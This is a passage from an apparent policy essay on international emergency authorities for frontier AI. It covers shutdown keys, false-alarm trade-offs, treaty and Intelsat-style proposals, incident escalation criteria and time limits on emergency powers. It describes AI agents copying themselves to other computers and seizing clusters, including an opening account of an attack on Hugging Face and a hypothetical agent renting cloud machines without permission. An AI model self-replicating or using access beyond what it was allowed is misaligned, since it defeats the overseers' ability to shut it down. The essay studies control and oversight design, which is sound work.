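None of these methods can shut down a model that has already copied itself to computers elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took control of several of its clusters, and a switch at OpenAI's data centres would not have turned those machines off. It would have stopped the agents only if they were still running on OpenAI's chips. A shutdown key is therefore most useful before a system has somewhere else to run.

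### False alarms

If any founder can halt the machines alone, the group will probably stop in time when the danger is real, but it will also stop more often for false alarms. Suppose all nine founders receive an ambiguous warning. Each has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a real danger in time and a 5 per cent chance of believing a false warning. The table assumes that they judge independently.

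| Founders needed to stop the machines | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of stopping for a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 37% |
| Two | 98% | 7% |
| Three | 91% | 0.8% |
| Five | 50% | 0.003% |

Requiring a second founder to agree prevents about four-fifths of the needless stops but raises the chance of missing a real danger from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. If there were 100 false warnings for every real one, the requirement would be worthwhile unless missing a real danger were more than about 1,700 times as harmful as a needless stop.

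MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If that run lasted 100 days and its costs were spread evenly, each idle day would waste about $10 billion. On these figures, a single key would be better only if the danger could do more than $17 trillion of damage. An AI system that took permanent control away from people would do far more damage than that, but one that broke into a government website would do less. It is therefore reasonable to let one founder act alone against the very worst dangers, but the case for letting it do so whenever something goes wrong is weak.

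The founders would not really judge independently, because five of the nine already share sensitive intelligence, which is partly why MacAskill chose them. So compared with what the table suggests, a second or third key would prevent fewer false alarms, and a single key would be less reliable.

### Coercion, and keys that nobody dares to use

A government with a shutdown key could threaten to use it for reasons unrelated to safety. If a shutdown costs $10 billion a day, even a small founding government could demand a trade concession or a larger share of the profits. In 2020, the United States blocked a ceasefire resolution over a mention of the World Health Organization, and a founding government could hold up an AI project in the same way.

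Pressure could also discourage countries from using their shutdown keys, and the keys would not deter much if everyone expected them to remain unused. The United States would host half of the machines, supply most of the money and probably protect several of the other founders militarily. New Zealand might hesitate to shut down an American data centre even with good evidence of danger. In 28 years no country used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, and using a shutdown key would be a more hostile act.

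Time limits could reduce both problems. If a stop ended after one day unless several other founders confirmed it, a founder could gain little by blackmail, and one that acted in good faith would have less to apologise for. The founder that ordered the stop would need to hand over its evidence during that day, and the rules would have to prevent it from repeating the same stop daily. The founders could also exclude computers that hospitals, banks or other essential services depend on, so that stopping a training run would not disrupt those services.

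Keeping the machines in several countries provides some protection even without switches. If the United States seized the project's data centres on its own soil, the other half of the computing would still be abroad, in countries that could cut the power themselves. It is probably more realistic to treat the switches as a supplement to this arrangement than to expect them to restrain a superpower that controls the building.

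### Would anyone obey an authority without a switch?

An authority that cannot stop an AI system itself has to rely on someone who can. American law backed the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June, but an international authority with no direct way to stop a system would be closer to the WHO, whose advice governments are free to ignore.

Even so, developers would probably obey an international authority in some cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026 without any order. An order for all developers to stop would be easier to obey than one aimed at a single company, as long as each developer believed the others had stopped.

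Governments would need inspections to believe that their rivals had complied. Scher and colleagues predict that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. An authority that had inspectors but no way to shut down AI systems itself could at least report who had complied. If it had neither, each government would have to trust its rivals when cheating was most tempting.

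The draft treaty and Intelsat for AGI also use trade as a penalty. Under the treaty, countries that don't join would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members. Intelsat for AGI would exclude countries not in good standing from all AI trade. These penalties could persuade a government over months or years, as its chips wear out or become outdated and must be replaced, but they would not stop a training run due to finish within days.

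A developer is least likely to obey an emergency order when it has its government's support and believes it is about to gain a decisive advantage. A fine or a trade ban may seem minor compared with control of the most powerful technology in the world. An authority that cannot shut systems down itself could still help with accidents, which the developer usually wants to end too, but it could do little to stop a deliberate race.

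### Prepared treaties and a UN platform

In a paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments draft treaties before a crisis. This would shorten the period after a disaster when governments want to act but have no treaty to sign, though it would not by itself create a standing authority. Scher and colleagues offer their own draft partly so that a text is ready in a crisis, and MacAskill wants a good version of his project to be available in case political opinion changes suddenly.

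The response to Chernobyl suggests that preparation can save a lot of time. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and on 26 September governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, so the negotiators had material to build on. Five months is very quick for a treaty but far too slow for managing the accident itself.

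The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains the proposal with the widest possible membership. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and universities in several countries. They complain that global rules take years to negotiate while AI changes within months, and that no international mechanism can be activated quickly to halt dangerous research.

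One proposal is a system of emergency intervention and joint response. When countries identified a potentially catastrophic risk, they would quickly coordinate measures such as suspending hazardous research, halting a model's deployment or freezing flows of money. The proposed institution is a United Nations platform that could work under a mandate from the General Assembly, with some authority to implement and oversee decisions. International conventions could gradually add obligations for member states.

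Fairness is a strong reason to involve the whole UN. The World Internet Conference cites a UN count of seven major AI governance initiatives. Only seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none. A General Assembly mandate would give those 118 countries a vote on the rules. The emergency mechanism is much less developed. The proposal does not specify who would declare an emergency, how they would vote, how long a suspension would last or who would carry it out.

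It cites the WHO's Emergency Committee as a precedent, but neither that committee nor the Director-General can suspend a laboratory's research or freeze its bank account. To combine the WHO's speed with the Security Council's binding powers, governments would have to give the new body more authority than either institution has over the countries that build frontier AI.

### Broad membership and real power

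| Proposal | Who makes the rules | Speed | Scope | Duration | How someone carries out an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | The United States and China at first | Hours for a pause | Training, chips and AI research | 30 days for rule changes; no fixed limit for pauses | Host governments and inspectors, then sanctions or force |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders and later members; the United States holds 52% | Minutes by switch or American decision; longer for major votes | The project, and members' large training runs outside it | Not specified | Shutdown switches, divided model weights and trade penalties |
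| Month-long convention | The United States, with advice from countries that also pause | Immediate after the panel's decision, if agreed beforehand | Frontier development | One month, with possible extension | Each government pauses its own developers |
| Treaties drafted before a crisis | The states that sign | Probably months after a crisis | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty |
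| UN platform | Potentially all 193 UN members | Rapid in intention, with no deadline | Research, deployment, technology and money | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these proposals both gives many countries a say in the rules and creates an authority that could enforce its orders against the leading developers. The draft treaty and Intelsat for AGI include inspectors or switches, but they leave the main decisions to one or two governments. The UN platform could give every country a vote, but it has no means of stopping a data centre. The European Commission combines the two better than any of these proposals, since 27 states wrote its rules and it can fine a company or keep a model off their market, but it cannot shut down a training run in California or Shenzhen.

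The combination is technically possible. A large assembly could vote on the trigger and appoint the authority, while inspectors with shutdown keys carried out its orders under a system like the one Scher and colleagues describe. But most of the machines are in the United States and China, which would have to let the inspectors in. They would probably demand a veto in return, as the great powers did in 1945, and a veto would protect the developers that the authority most needs to be able to stop.

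Host governments might accept a brief stop more easily than an indefinite one. If the authority could halt a run for no more than two or three days, a host government would risk losing some money and time but would keep its say over what happened next. It might give up its veto for those days if the same rule applied to its rival.

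## Which decisions about frontier AI can be settled in advance?

A host government would want to know what could trigger a stop before it gave up its veto, even for two or three days. The members can define the trigger as a number, such as a training run of more than 10^25 operations, or as a standard, such as "imminent grave harm", which someone then has to apply to the facts. Traffic law uses both, with speed limits and a general ban on careless driving.

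A numerical threshold is quick to apply and hard to dispute, and members know beforehand what they have agreed to. But it also catches some harmless cases, and a developer can avoid it by staying just below it. A standard covers dangers that nobody foresaw, but the person who applies it may interpret it too broadly or be afraid to act on it.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that precise rules take more effort to write, because lawmakers must decide the answer beforehand, while standards take more effort to apply, because someone must decide it in each case. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. By that reasoning, numerical thresholds suit the licensing of training runs, and standards suit emergencies, which are rare and differ from one another. However, emergencies also leave officials the least time to work out what a standard requires.

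Existing AI laws use both numerical thresholds and criteria that require judgment. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents, including breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, doubt that anyone could test for such a breach under time pressure. They also note that fixed numbers exclude incidents just below the line. An accident that injured 40 people would fall short of California's casualty threshold, though other parts of the law cover some smaller incidents.

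Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for legal terms before an incident. EU rules for banks already define major computer failures this way, using several thresholds, including 10 per cent of users affected, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. Several rough measures together probably capture "serious" better than any one of them, and an official can check them in an afternoon.

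### A strict rule with a costly exception

Members could also write a strict rule and allow exceptions that carry a penalty. Economists studied this arrangement as a response to inflation. A government can briefly raise employment by letting prices rise faster than workers expect. But workers come to expect the faster rise and ask for higher wages, so the country ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs.

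Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a country can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does, because workers then expect lower inflation. But such a banker does too little to protect jobs after a large shock, such as a sudden jump in the price of oil.

As a remedy, the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that the government appoint a strict central banker but keep the right to override the banker at some loss to itself. In her model, employers and workers agree on wages, then a shock hits the economy, and the banker chooses a policy that the government either accepts or overrides. After a small shock, overriding isn't worth the loss, so the banker can stay strict. After a large one, the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being overridden. Lohmann (2003)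 points out in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the government in this model never has to use its power.

As a simplified example for AI, suppose a standing authority enforces a ceiling on the size of training runs, and developers ask for 100 exceptions. In 95 ordinary cases, the members would gain 5 units immediately by granting the exception but lose 9 later, because other developers would stop taking the ceiling seriously. In the other five cases, refusing would do 60 units of harm, perhaps because the model would help contain an epidemic. The members tend to neglect the later loss, and they lose 10 units each time they override the authority.

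| Arrangement | Loss in 95 ordinary cases | Loss in 5 exceptional cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Members decide every case | 380 | 0 | 380 |
| Members can override at a cost of 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The loss of 50 remains even if the members never override the authority. The authority makes concessions only until the remaining harm falls to 10, because beyond that point an override would hurt the members more than it helped them.

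The strict rule with an exception does best here because the loss from an override is larger than the temptation in an ordinary case (5) but smaller than the harm in an exceptional one (60). Members would use the override all the time if that loss were below 5, and never if it were above 60, which would make the ceiling completely rigid.

In *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, Mihov and Sibert (2002) find it implausible that a government could set this cost precisely or choose a central banker with exactly the right preferences. They also doubt that anyone can define the exceptional case. For example, British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", but a government might claim such circumstances before an election. They suggest a committee with staggered terms instead. In their model, new members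 who would prefer to be lenient stay strict in small cases to build a reputation, but give way in large ones without needing to be overridden.

Lohmann argues that an override harms those who make it only if an audience notices and can punish them. Voters can punish a government severely, but few of them follow monetary policy closely enough to tell a good excuse from a bad one. Experts can tell the difference but have less power to punish. Germany's central bank often missed the monetary targets it announced from 1973 onwards. It explained each miss to a small group of specialists, and its reputation did not suffer.

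International bodies are harder to protect from being overridden. Lohmann thinks the International Monetary Fund performs poorly partly because voters in rich countries pay little attention to it. An AI authority would probably have the same problem, so its members would need rules that make overriding it difficult. They could require a large majority in a public vote, with written reasons and the authority's evidence attached. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty lacks such rules and lets either the United States or China veto an emergency change without any set penalty.

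### Eight questions about an incident

Gomez and colleagues wanted to settle in advance when an AI incident needs an international response. They began with 27 possible criteria and looked for ones that mattered to the decision, had a precedent in other fields and were usable with the little information available early on. They dropped the question of whether anyone intended the harm, for example, because responders rarely know at first. The eight that remain form a sequence of questions:

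1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Is the system within scope? (The framework excludes no field, not even military use.)
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a wider pattern?
5. Has it caused severe harm of a recognised kind?
6. Does containing it, or dealing with its spread across borders, require international coordination?
7. Will irreversible harm affect other countries?
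8. Was it a near miss, or a warning of a danger that nobody has under control?

Depending on the answers, the responders escalate the incident, send other countries an alert or take no international action.

The third question contains three unconditional triggers. Responders escalate at once if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They do the same if someone has taken the weights of a model that would greatly help people who misuse it, and nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained. They also escalate if nobody has confirmed that the developer can correct the system or shut it down. None of these triggers requires proof of harm, because a developer can tell that its weights were taken but not how the thief is using them. The WHO's rule that governments must always report smallpox works the same way.

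Imagine a Canadian company is testing an agent that manages computer servers. On Monday morning, staff discover that it has rented machines from cloud companies in Ireland and Singapore and started copies of itself there. They shut down the original but can't tell whether the copies are still running. Nobody is hurt, and the only known loss is the $40,000 the Canadian company owes for the machines.

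The first two answers are yes. The third is also yes, because the company cannot confirm that it can shut down the copies, so the incident goes to other governments that morning. The word "confirmed" means that a developer who isn't sure must escalate.

Now suppose the company had reached both cloud providers within an hour and they had deleted every copy. None of the immediate triggers would apply. For the fourth question, responders would look for earlier incidents with the same cause, going back about 30 days for shared technology, 60 for similar uses and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. If another Canadian company's model had rented servers without permission 70 days earlier, responders would assess the two cases together. The combined loss would still not be severe. Since there would be no harm abroad, nothing spreading and nothing irreversible, they would reach the eighth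 question and send an alert, because the same thing could happen to other developers.

The sixth question is less well designed because it requires escalation whenever harm is confirmed in two or more countries, however small the harm. If the Irish and Singaporean companies had each lost $100 in unpaid bills, the contained incident would have gone from an alert to a full escalation. Members would need to add a minimum level of harm, or the authority would spend much of its time on trivial cases.

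Gomez and colleagues also tried the criteria on ten real cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers, and that ten cases cannot represent every kind of risk.

The criteria determine when to involve other countries, but not what to do next. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes proportionate responses to different classes of loss-of-control incidents, but it lists not discussing international coordination among its main limitations. A standing authority would need both the criteria and the responses, and its members would need to decide beforehand which measures it may order for each class of incident.

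### When most alarms are false

Serious dangers are presumably rare, so even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an authority monitors 10,000 training runs, of which 100 are dangerous. Its tests raise an alarm for 95 per cent of the dangerous runs and 5 per cent of the safe ones. That gives 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of the alarms are true.

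An alarm then justifies a measure only if the measure causes less than 16 per cent of the harm it would prevent if the alarm were correct. Suppose each dangerous run would do 100 units of harm. A short hold that causes 5 units of harm per alarm causes 2,950 units in total and prevents 9,500. A lasting ban that causes 50 units per alarm prevents the same harm but causes 29,500.

This assumes that the measure costs the same whether or not the danger is real, and prevents all of the harm if it is. It also assumes that people can measure costs and harms on one scale and care only about the average result. If a hold prevented only half the harm, it would have to cost less than 8 per cent to be worthwhile, so a hold costing 5 per cent would still be justified. The result depends much more on how common real dangers are, which nobody knows for frontier AI.

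| Share of runs that are dangerous | Chance that an alarm is true | Short hold (5%) | Lasting ban (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1% | 16% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 10% | 68% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

A short hold by itself may only postpone the harm, so its main value is to give investigators time to run another test. In the 1 per cent case, if a second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, a second alarm raises the chance of real danger from 16 to 78 per cent, which is enough to justify the lasting ban. If the second test finds nothing, the chance falls back to about 1 per cent and the run can resume. But two tests by the same team may well make the same mistakes, so the second should use a different method or different people.

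Under this approach, about five in six alarms would be false, and governments may cooperate less after each one, which would make later holds more costly. The calculation also gives little guidance about the worst dangers, because someone who fears human extinction can use it to justify almost any measure at a probability of 1.9 per cent, or even 0.01 per cent. Members who disagree about such risks can still agree on how long each hold may last and how many the authority may order in a year.

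### Planning for the wrong emergency

All of these rules depend on people having some idea of what the emergency will look like. Before 2020, the British government considered pandemic influenza one of the gravest risks to the country. It wrote a detailed strategy in 2011, stockpiled antiviral drugs and rehearsed its response in 2016. In its 2017 risk register, it estimated that an outbreak of some other new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 in the United Kingdom.

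The UK's influenza planners assumed that the virus could not be stopped, so their strategy focused on treating the sick and keeping the country running. Flu drugs did not work against Covid-19, and the government soon abandoned the strategy. A public inquiry led by Heather Hallett concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The legal preparations were more useful. After the 2016 exercise, officials had drafted an emergency bill for influenza. They adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which became law six days after ministers introduced it. For the lockdown in England, the government used a public health law that Parliament had rewritten in 2008 to cover infection or contamination of any kind. Because its trigger was so broad, that law applied to a disease the detailed plans had missed.

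This supports the argument that broad discretion is the best preparation for surprises. Lohmann similarly argues about monetary policy that because people can expect unforeseen events, they should design institutions that can cope with them. But the British law also shows the drawbacks of broad discretion. On 26 March 2020 the health secretary used it to confine people to their homes, and the House of Commons did not vote on the order until May. Critics argued that Parliament had never meant the law to allow so much, and the Court of Appeal did not reject that argument until December.

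Numerical triggers for AI go out of date even if planners correctly identify the danger. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model is trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth as many. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that rivalled leading American ones on many tests with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Tests of ability also go out of date, because stronger models eventually pass all of them.

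The EU dealt with this by allowing discretion alongside its numerical threshold. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities warrant it. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. This resembles the 30-day threshold changes in the draft treaty on superintelligence, except that those changes lapse unless they are confirmed. Gomez and colleagues also want regular reviews of their immediate triggers, since the current three reflect what people feared in 2026.

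A broad trigger is easier to accept if the measure it authorizes is limited. The members might let an official stop a training run for three days on suspicion of any grave danger. A stop of several months could require specific evidence, such as a failed test, and a vote. If the official misjudged an unfamiliar danger, the members would lose three days of training. They would also have those three days to meet if a danger didn't produce the evidence required for the longer stop.

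### What can and cannot be undone

Short stops suit delegation partly because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume training from the latest one. By contrast, nobody can recall model weights once they are public. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

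| Decision | What remains after a reversal | What members could settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run for a few days | Lost time and idle chips | A broad trigger, a short time limit and one office that can act alone |
| Cut off a released model | Disrupted users and less trust in the product | The evidence needed, exempt users and a review within days |
| Release a model on the developer's own servers | Whatever people learned or did before access ended | The tests it must pass, with no release until it passes |
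| Publish or share weights | Copies beyond anyone's control | A procedure for voting on each case |
| Attack a data centre | Deaths, destroyed equipment and possible retaliation | A procedure for voting on each case |

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why irreversible decisions deserve special caution. Someone who waits for new information can still choose either option, and that freedom has value. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring a gain of 10 units if the model is safe and a loss of 200 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 4 per cent. Publishing now has an expected value of 1.6 (0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200), which is better than never publishing. If a month of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, at a loss of 1 unit, waiting has a higher expected value of 8.6 (0.96 × 10 − 1), because the developer would publish only a safe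 model.

Gomez and colleagues apply this idea to the harm from an incident. They ask whether anyone can halt the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can repair the system and whether society can recover. Responders may know the first answer within hours but the last only after years, so early on they should use the worst estimate that fits the evidence. One of their examples is a Russian network that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, some of which AI chatbots have repeated as fact. A developer can block the network's websites, but removing their influence from a finished model may require retraining it.

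A decision not to stop can be irreversible too. If an authority waits and a dangerous model copies itself to other computers, the authority may never get another chance to stop it. This is a strong argument for allowing brief stops on weak evidence. But a stop becomes harder to undo as it gets longer, because staff leave, rivals catch up and patients go without treatments that the model might have helped to find. An official's right to impose a stop should therefore expire well before these losses become large.

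The use of force is the hardest decision to settle in advance, because it can't be undone and may also be where speed matters most. If a government were days from completing a system that its rivals considered catastrophic, the rivals might want authority to attack before anyone could vote. But an intelligence error could then start a war over a harmless data centre. Of the decisions in the table, a broad body has the most reason to keep its vote on this one, even if it sometimes votes too late.

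### Routine management and Intelsat

Emergency powers don't speed up a shared project's daily work. Members could do that by handing routine management to someone else, as governments did with satellites in the 1960s. The United States created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build a worldwide communications system with other countries, and in August 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how COMSAT ran the system day to day and hired other companies to develop the technology. A committee of members supervised COMSAT, with votes in proportion to each country's expected use of the system.

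The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes worth 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

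This rule could suit an AI project better than a fixed majority. Members would have time to object and bargain, but they would gain less by stalling because the threshold drops on a known date. An AI project would probably need a deadline much shorter than 60 days for some decisions.

Intelsat worked quickly. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Negotiations over permanent rules began that year and the new agreements took effect only in 1973, but COMSAT kept running the network throughout. This is good evidence that many governments can argue for years about who should control a technology while a manager keeps it working.

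Intelsat is weaker evidence that such a project could beat a determined rival. The United States already had a large lead in communications satellites, and COMSAT had ordered the first one before Intelsat existed. The Soviet Union had little need for an international system and set up its own only in 1971. Unlike frontier AI developers, COMSAT was not competing against companies that might overtake it within months.

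COMSAT managed Intelsat's system for all members and also represented the United States on the committee that supervised it. European governments considered this a conflict of interest. They also resented how much of the work went to American manufacturers, because Intelsat awarded contracts by price and quality and European industry could rarely compete. The permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent, replaced COMSAT as manager and added an assembly in which each country had one vote.

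The Europeans had accepted American control at first because the interim agreement promised this renegotiation. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could count on a stronger position later. Forethought notes that the opposite might happen with AGI. If the leading country's advantage kept growing, it would have less reason to give up control, and a promise to renegotiate might be worth very little. The early decisions could also matter most. By 1973 the other members had more votes, but the United States had already secured the type of satellite it wanted.

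Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would manage the AGI project much as COMSAT managed Intelsat, but AI gives a manager far more power than satellites did. The manager's staff would be the first to know what a new model could do, and could use it for their own research before the other members had seen it. Some seemingly routine decisions, such as who may use an unreleased model, would therefore need outside supervision from the start.

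The members would also need a way to replace the manager quickly. COMSAT's term as manager did not end until 1979, six years after the permanent agreements took effect. By then other countries had learned to run the system, and the long handover did little harm. A manager that kept control of the most capable AI for six years after the members had voted to replace it could use that time to prevent its replacement.

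## Do emergency powers stay limited and temporary?

An office with emergency powers might also refuse to give them up, or might declare an emergency whenever it wanted its own way. The members of a broad body would then still formally have votes, but whoever could declare an emergency would make the real decisions.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens with the words "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He thought no law could define an emergency beforehand, so one person had to decide both whether it existed and what to do about it. In his view, a constitution could name that person but couldn't set limits that would hold in a crisis. If he was right, careful drafting of triggers and time limits for an AI authority would achieve little.

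Events in Germany seemed to support him. Article 48 of its constitution let the president issue emergency decrees, and parliament could cancel them by majority vote. Parliament did so on 18 July 1930, by 236 votes to 222. President Hindenburg dissolved parliament the same day and issued new decrees soon afterwards. In February 1933 he signed another decree that suspended basic civil liberties, and it stayed in force until 1945.

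However, that constitution had a particular flaw, since the president could dismiss the body meant to check him. Other constitutions have held up better. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), Astrid Séville argues that no recent crisis in an established Western democracy resembles the lawless moment Schmitt described. Germany's response to Covid-19 suspended individual rights but mostly followed steps set out in existing law. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* adds that even the most extreme emergency powers never leave a state entirely subject to one person's will, because informal sources of power also constrain a ruler.

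### One body declares, another acts

The oldest constitutional answer to Schmitt is the Roman dictatorship, which *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) treats as the classic model of a limited emergency power. When the Senate judged that there was an emergency, it asked the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator, and one of them chose someone other than himself. The dictator could command the army and suspend normal legal protections, but he had to leave office within six months, and his decrees lapsed when he did. He was appointed to save the existing constitution and had no authority to replace it.

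Romans appointed dozens of dictators in the three centuries before 202 BC, and ancient writers don't report that any of them used the office to take over the state. The office then went unused for 120 years, until Sulla captured Rome with his own army and revived it in 82 BC, without a time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The rules worked for as long as no general had soldiers who would follow him against the Senate.

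Modern writers may make too much of the Roman dictatorship, which is more useful as a design than as proof that the design works. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood", and van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, disputes a common belief about the dictator's powers. The accounts of the early dictators also come from authors who lived centuries later.

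The World Health Organization's Director-General both declares an emergency and decides what to recommend. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, suggest that a committee of member states could declare the emergency, and that only then could another part of the organisation choose the measures. An AI treaty could similarly have an expert panel declare the emergency and a separate board issue the orders. MacAskill's month-long convention divides the work similarly.

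A second body takes time to respond, although American authorities obtained three separate approvals within one weekend in 2023. If a crisis left only hours to act, the board could order a stop immediately, which would end after two days unless the panel confirmed the emergency.

### Renewals that need more votes each time

A time limit means little if the same majority can keep renewing the emergency. In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, worried that each terrorist attack would lead to harsher and more lasting laws, proposed raising the majority needed to renew. Under his plan, the president could act alone for about a week, and a simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two months. The next renewal would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

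Suppose an assembly of 100 countries applies this rule to a halt on a class of AI training runs. The authority orders the halt, and 85 members support it a week later. Support then falls by eight votes every two months as the danger seems to fade.

| Time of the vote | Votes needed to renew | Members who can end the halt | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one week | 51 | 50 | 85 | Renewed |
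| Two months later | 60 | 41 | 77 | Renewed |
| Four months later | 70 | 31 | 69 | Halt ends |
| Any later vote | 80 | 21 | No vote held | No vote held |

Members can end the halt by voting against it or by staying away. A minority of 31 ends it after about four months. With the same loss of support, the halt would have lasted ten months if each renewal had needed only a simple majority, and 14 months if it had continued until two-thirds of the members voted to stop it.

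The minority might be wrong. In the example, 69 countries still consider the training runs dangerous when the halt ends. The other 31 could include countries whose companies want to resume, and allies who voted with them in exchange for trade deals. Rising majorities therefore make most sense when the authority can order a new halt if new evidence appears. The rules would have to forbid the authority from declaring a second emergency on the same evidence, or it could return to the lowest threshold whenever it lost a vote.

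Requiring rising majorities also does little to limit emergency powers while fear is widespread. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress authorised military force against those responsible by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. The authorisation had no end date and is still in force. In November 2015, France's National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend a state of emergency. Ackerman wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, so that critics would have the facts by the time public fear began to fade.

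South Africa's constitution contains a milder version of his idea. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months, and any further extension needs 60 per cent. The government has never used this procedure. During the pandemic it relied on a disaster law that let a minister extend the special measures one month at a time without a vote in parliament, and the measures stayed in place for about two years. Ferejohn and Pasquino had already noticed that established democracies rarely use the emergency clauses in their constitutions and instead rely on ordinary laws that grant special powers. A strict procedure therefore doesn't restrain a government that can use an easier one for the same purpose.

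### Powers that stayed and powers that shrank

International organisations have sometimes taken emergency powers that nobody had clearly given them. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen compared six cases in a 2019 book, which he summarises in E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*. Some of these powers became permanent, which is known as a ratchet effect. In other cases, opponents forced the organisation to accept new limits.

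Two of the cases come from the UN Security Council after the attacks of September 2001. Within three weeks, and without a public debate, the Council ordered every country to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze suspects' money. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) explains that the Council's previous orders had concerned particular conflicts, whereas this resolution applied to all countries indefinitely. In effect, it imposed parts of a 1999 convention that only a minority of states had ratified. The Council passed a similar resolution in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, over objections from Brazil, India, Pakistan and others. When it passed another in 2014, hardly anyone outside universities protested.

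Every country had to freeze the assets of anyone on the Council's list of terrorist suspects, and the people listed had no court or tribunal to appeal to. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measures against him because he had no chance to defend himself. The Council appointed an independent ombudsperson in response, and in 2011 it changed the default rule. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012, after 11 years.

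The WHO also had one case of each kind. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, it warned travellers to avoid areas in Canada, China and Taiwan, although it had no mandate to do so. The outbreak ended within months, after 774 deaths, and member states gave the WHO formal emergency powers two years later. By contrast, its 2009 H1N1 declaration led to a backlash and new limits. The last two cases come from the euro crisis. Governments set up rescue funds that lent only to countries that accepted strict economic conditions, and the European Central Bank offered to buy the bonds of governments in distress. The EU's highest court upheld both arrangements, and both still exist.

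Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on whether supporters or opponents of the power persuade the wider audience about its proportionality. Supporters have to show that the danger continues and the measures work, while opponents have to show that the measures do too much harm. The Security Council's new laws interfered mainly with the sovereignty of states, and fear of terrorism was still high when members argued over them in 2004. The suspect list took away individuals' right to a hearing, and the main dispute over it came after public fear had declined. The United States and most other permanent members supported both powers, so their preferences alone can't explain why the lawmaking power survived intact and the listing power didn't.

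Vabulas (2020) questions this account in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, a review of the book. She points out that a supposed ratchet may be an ordinary reform. If the normal rules failed in a crisis, members might have good reason to keep the rules that worked. She also suspects that persuasion matters less than the consent of powerful states, and that the theory may amount to the claim that small changes last and large ones don't.

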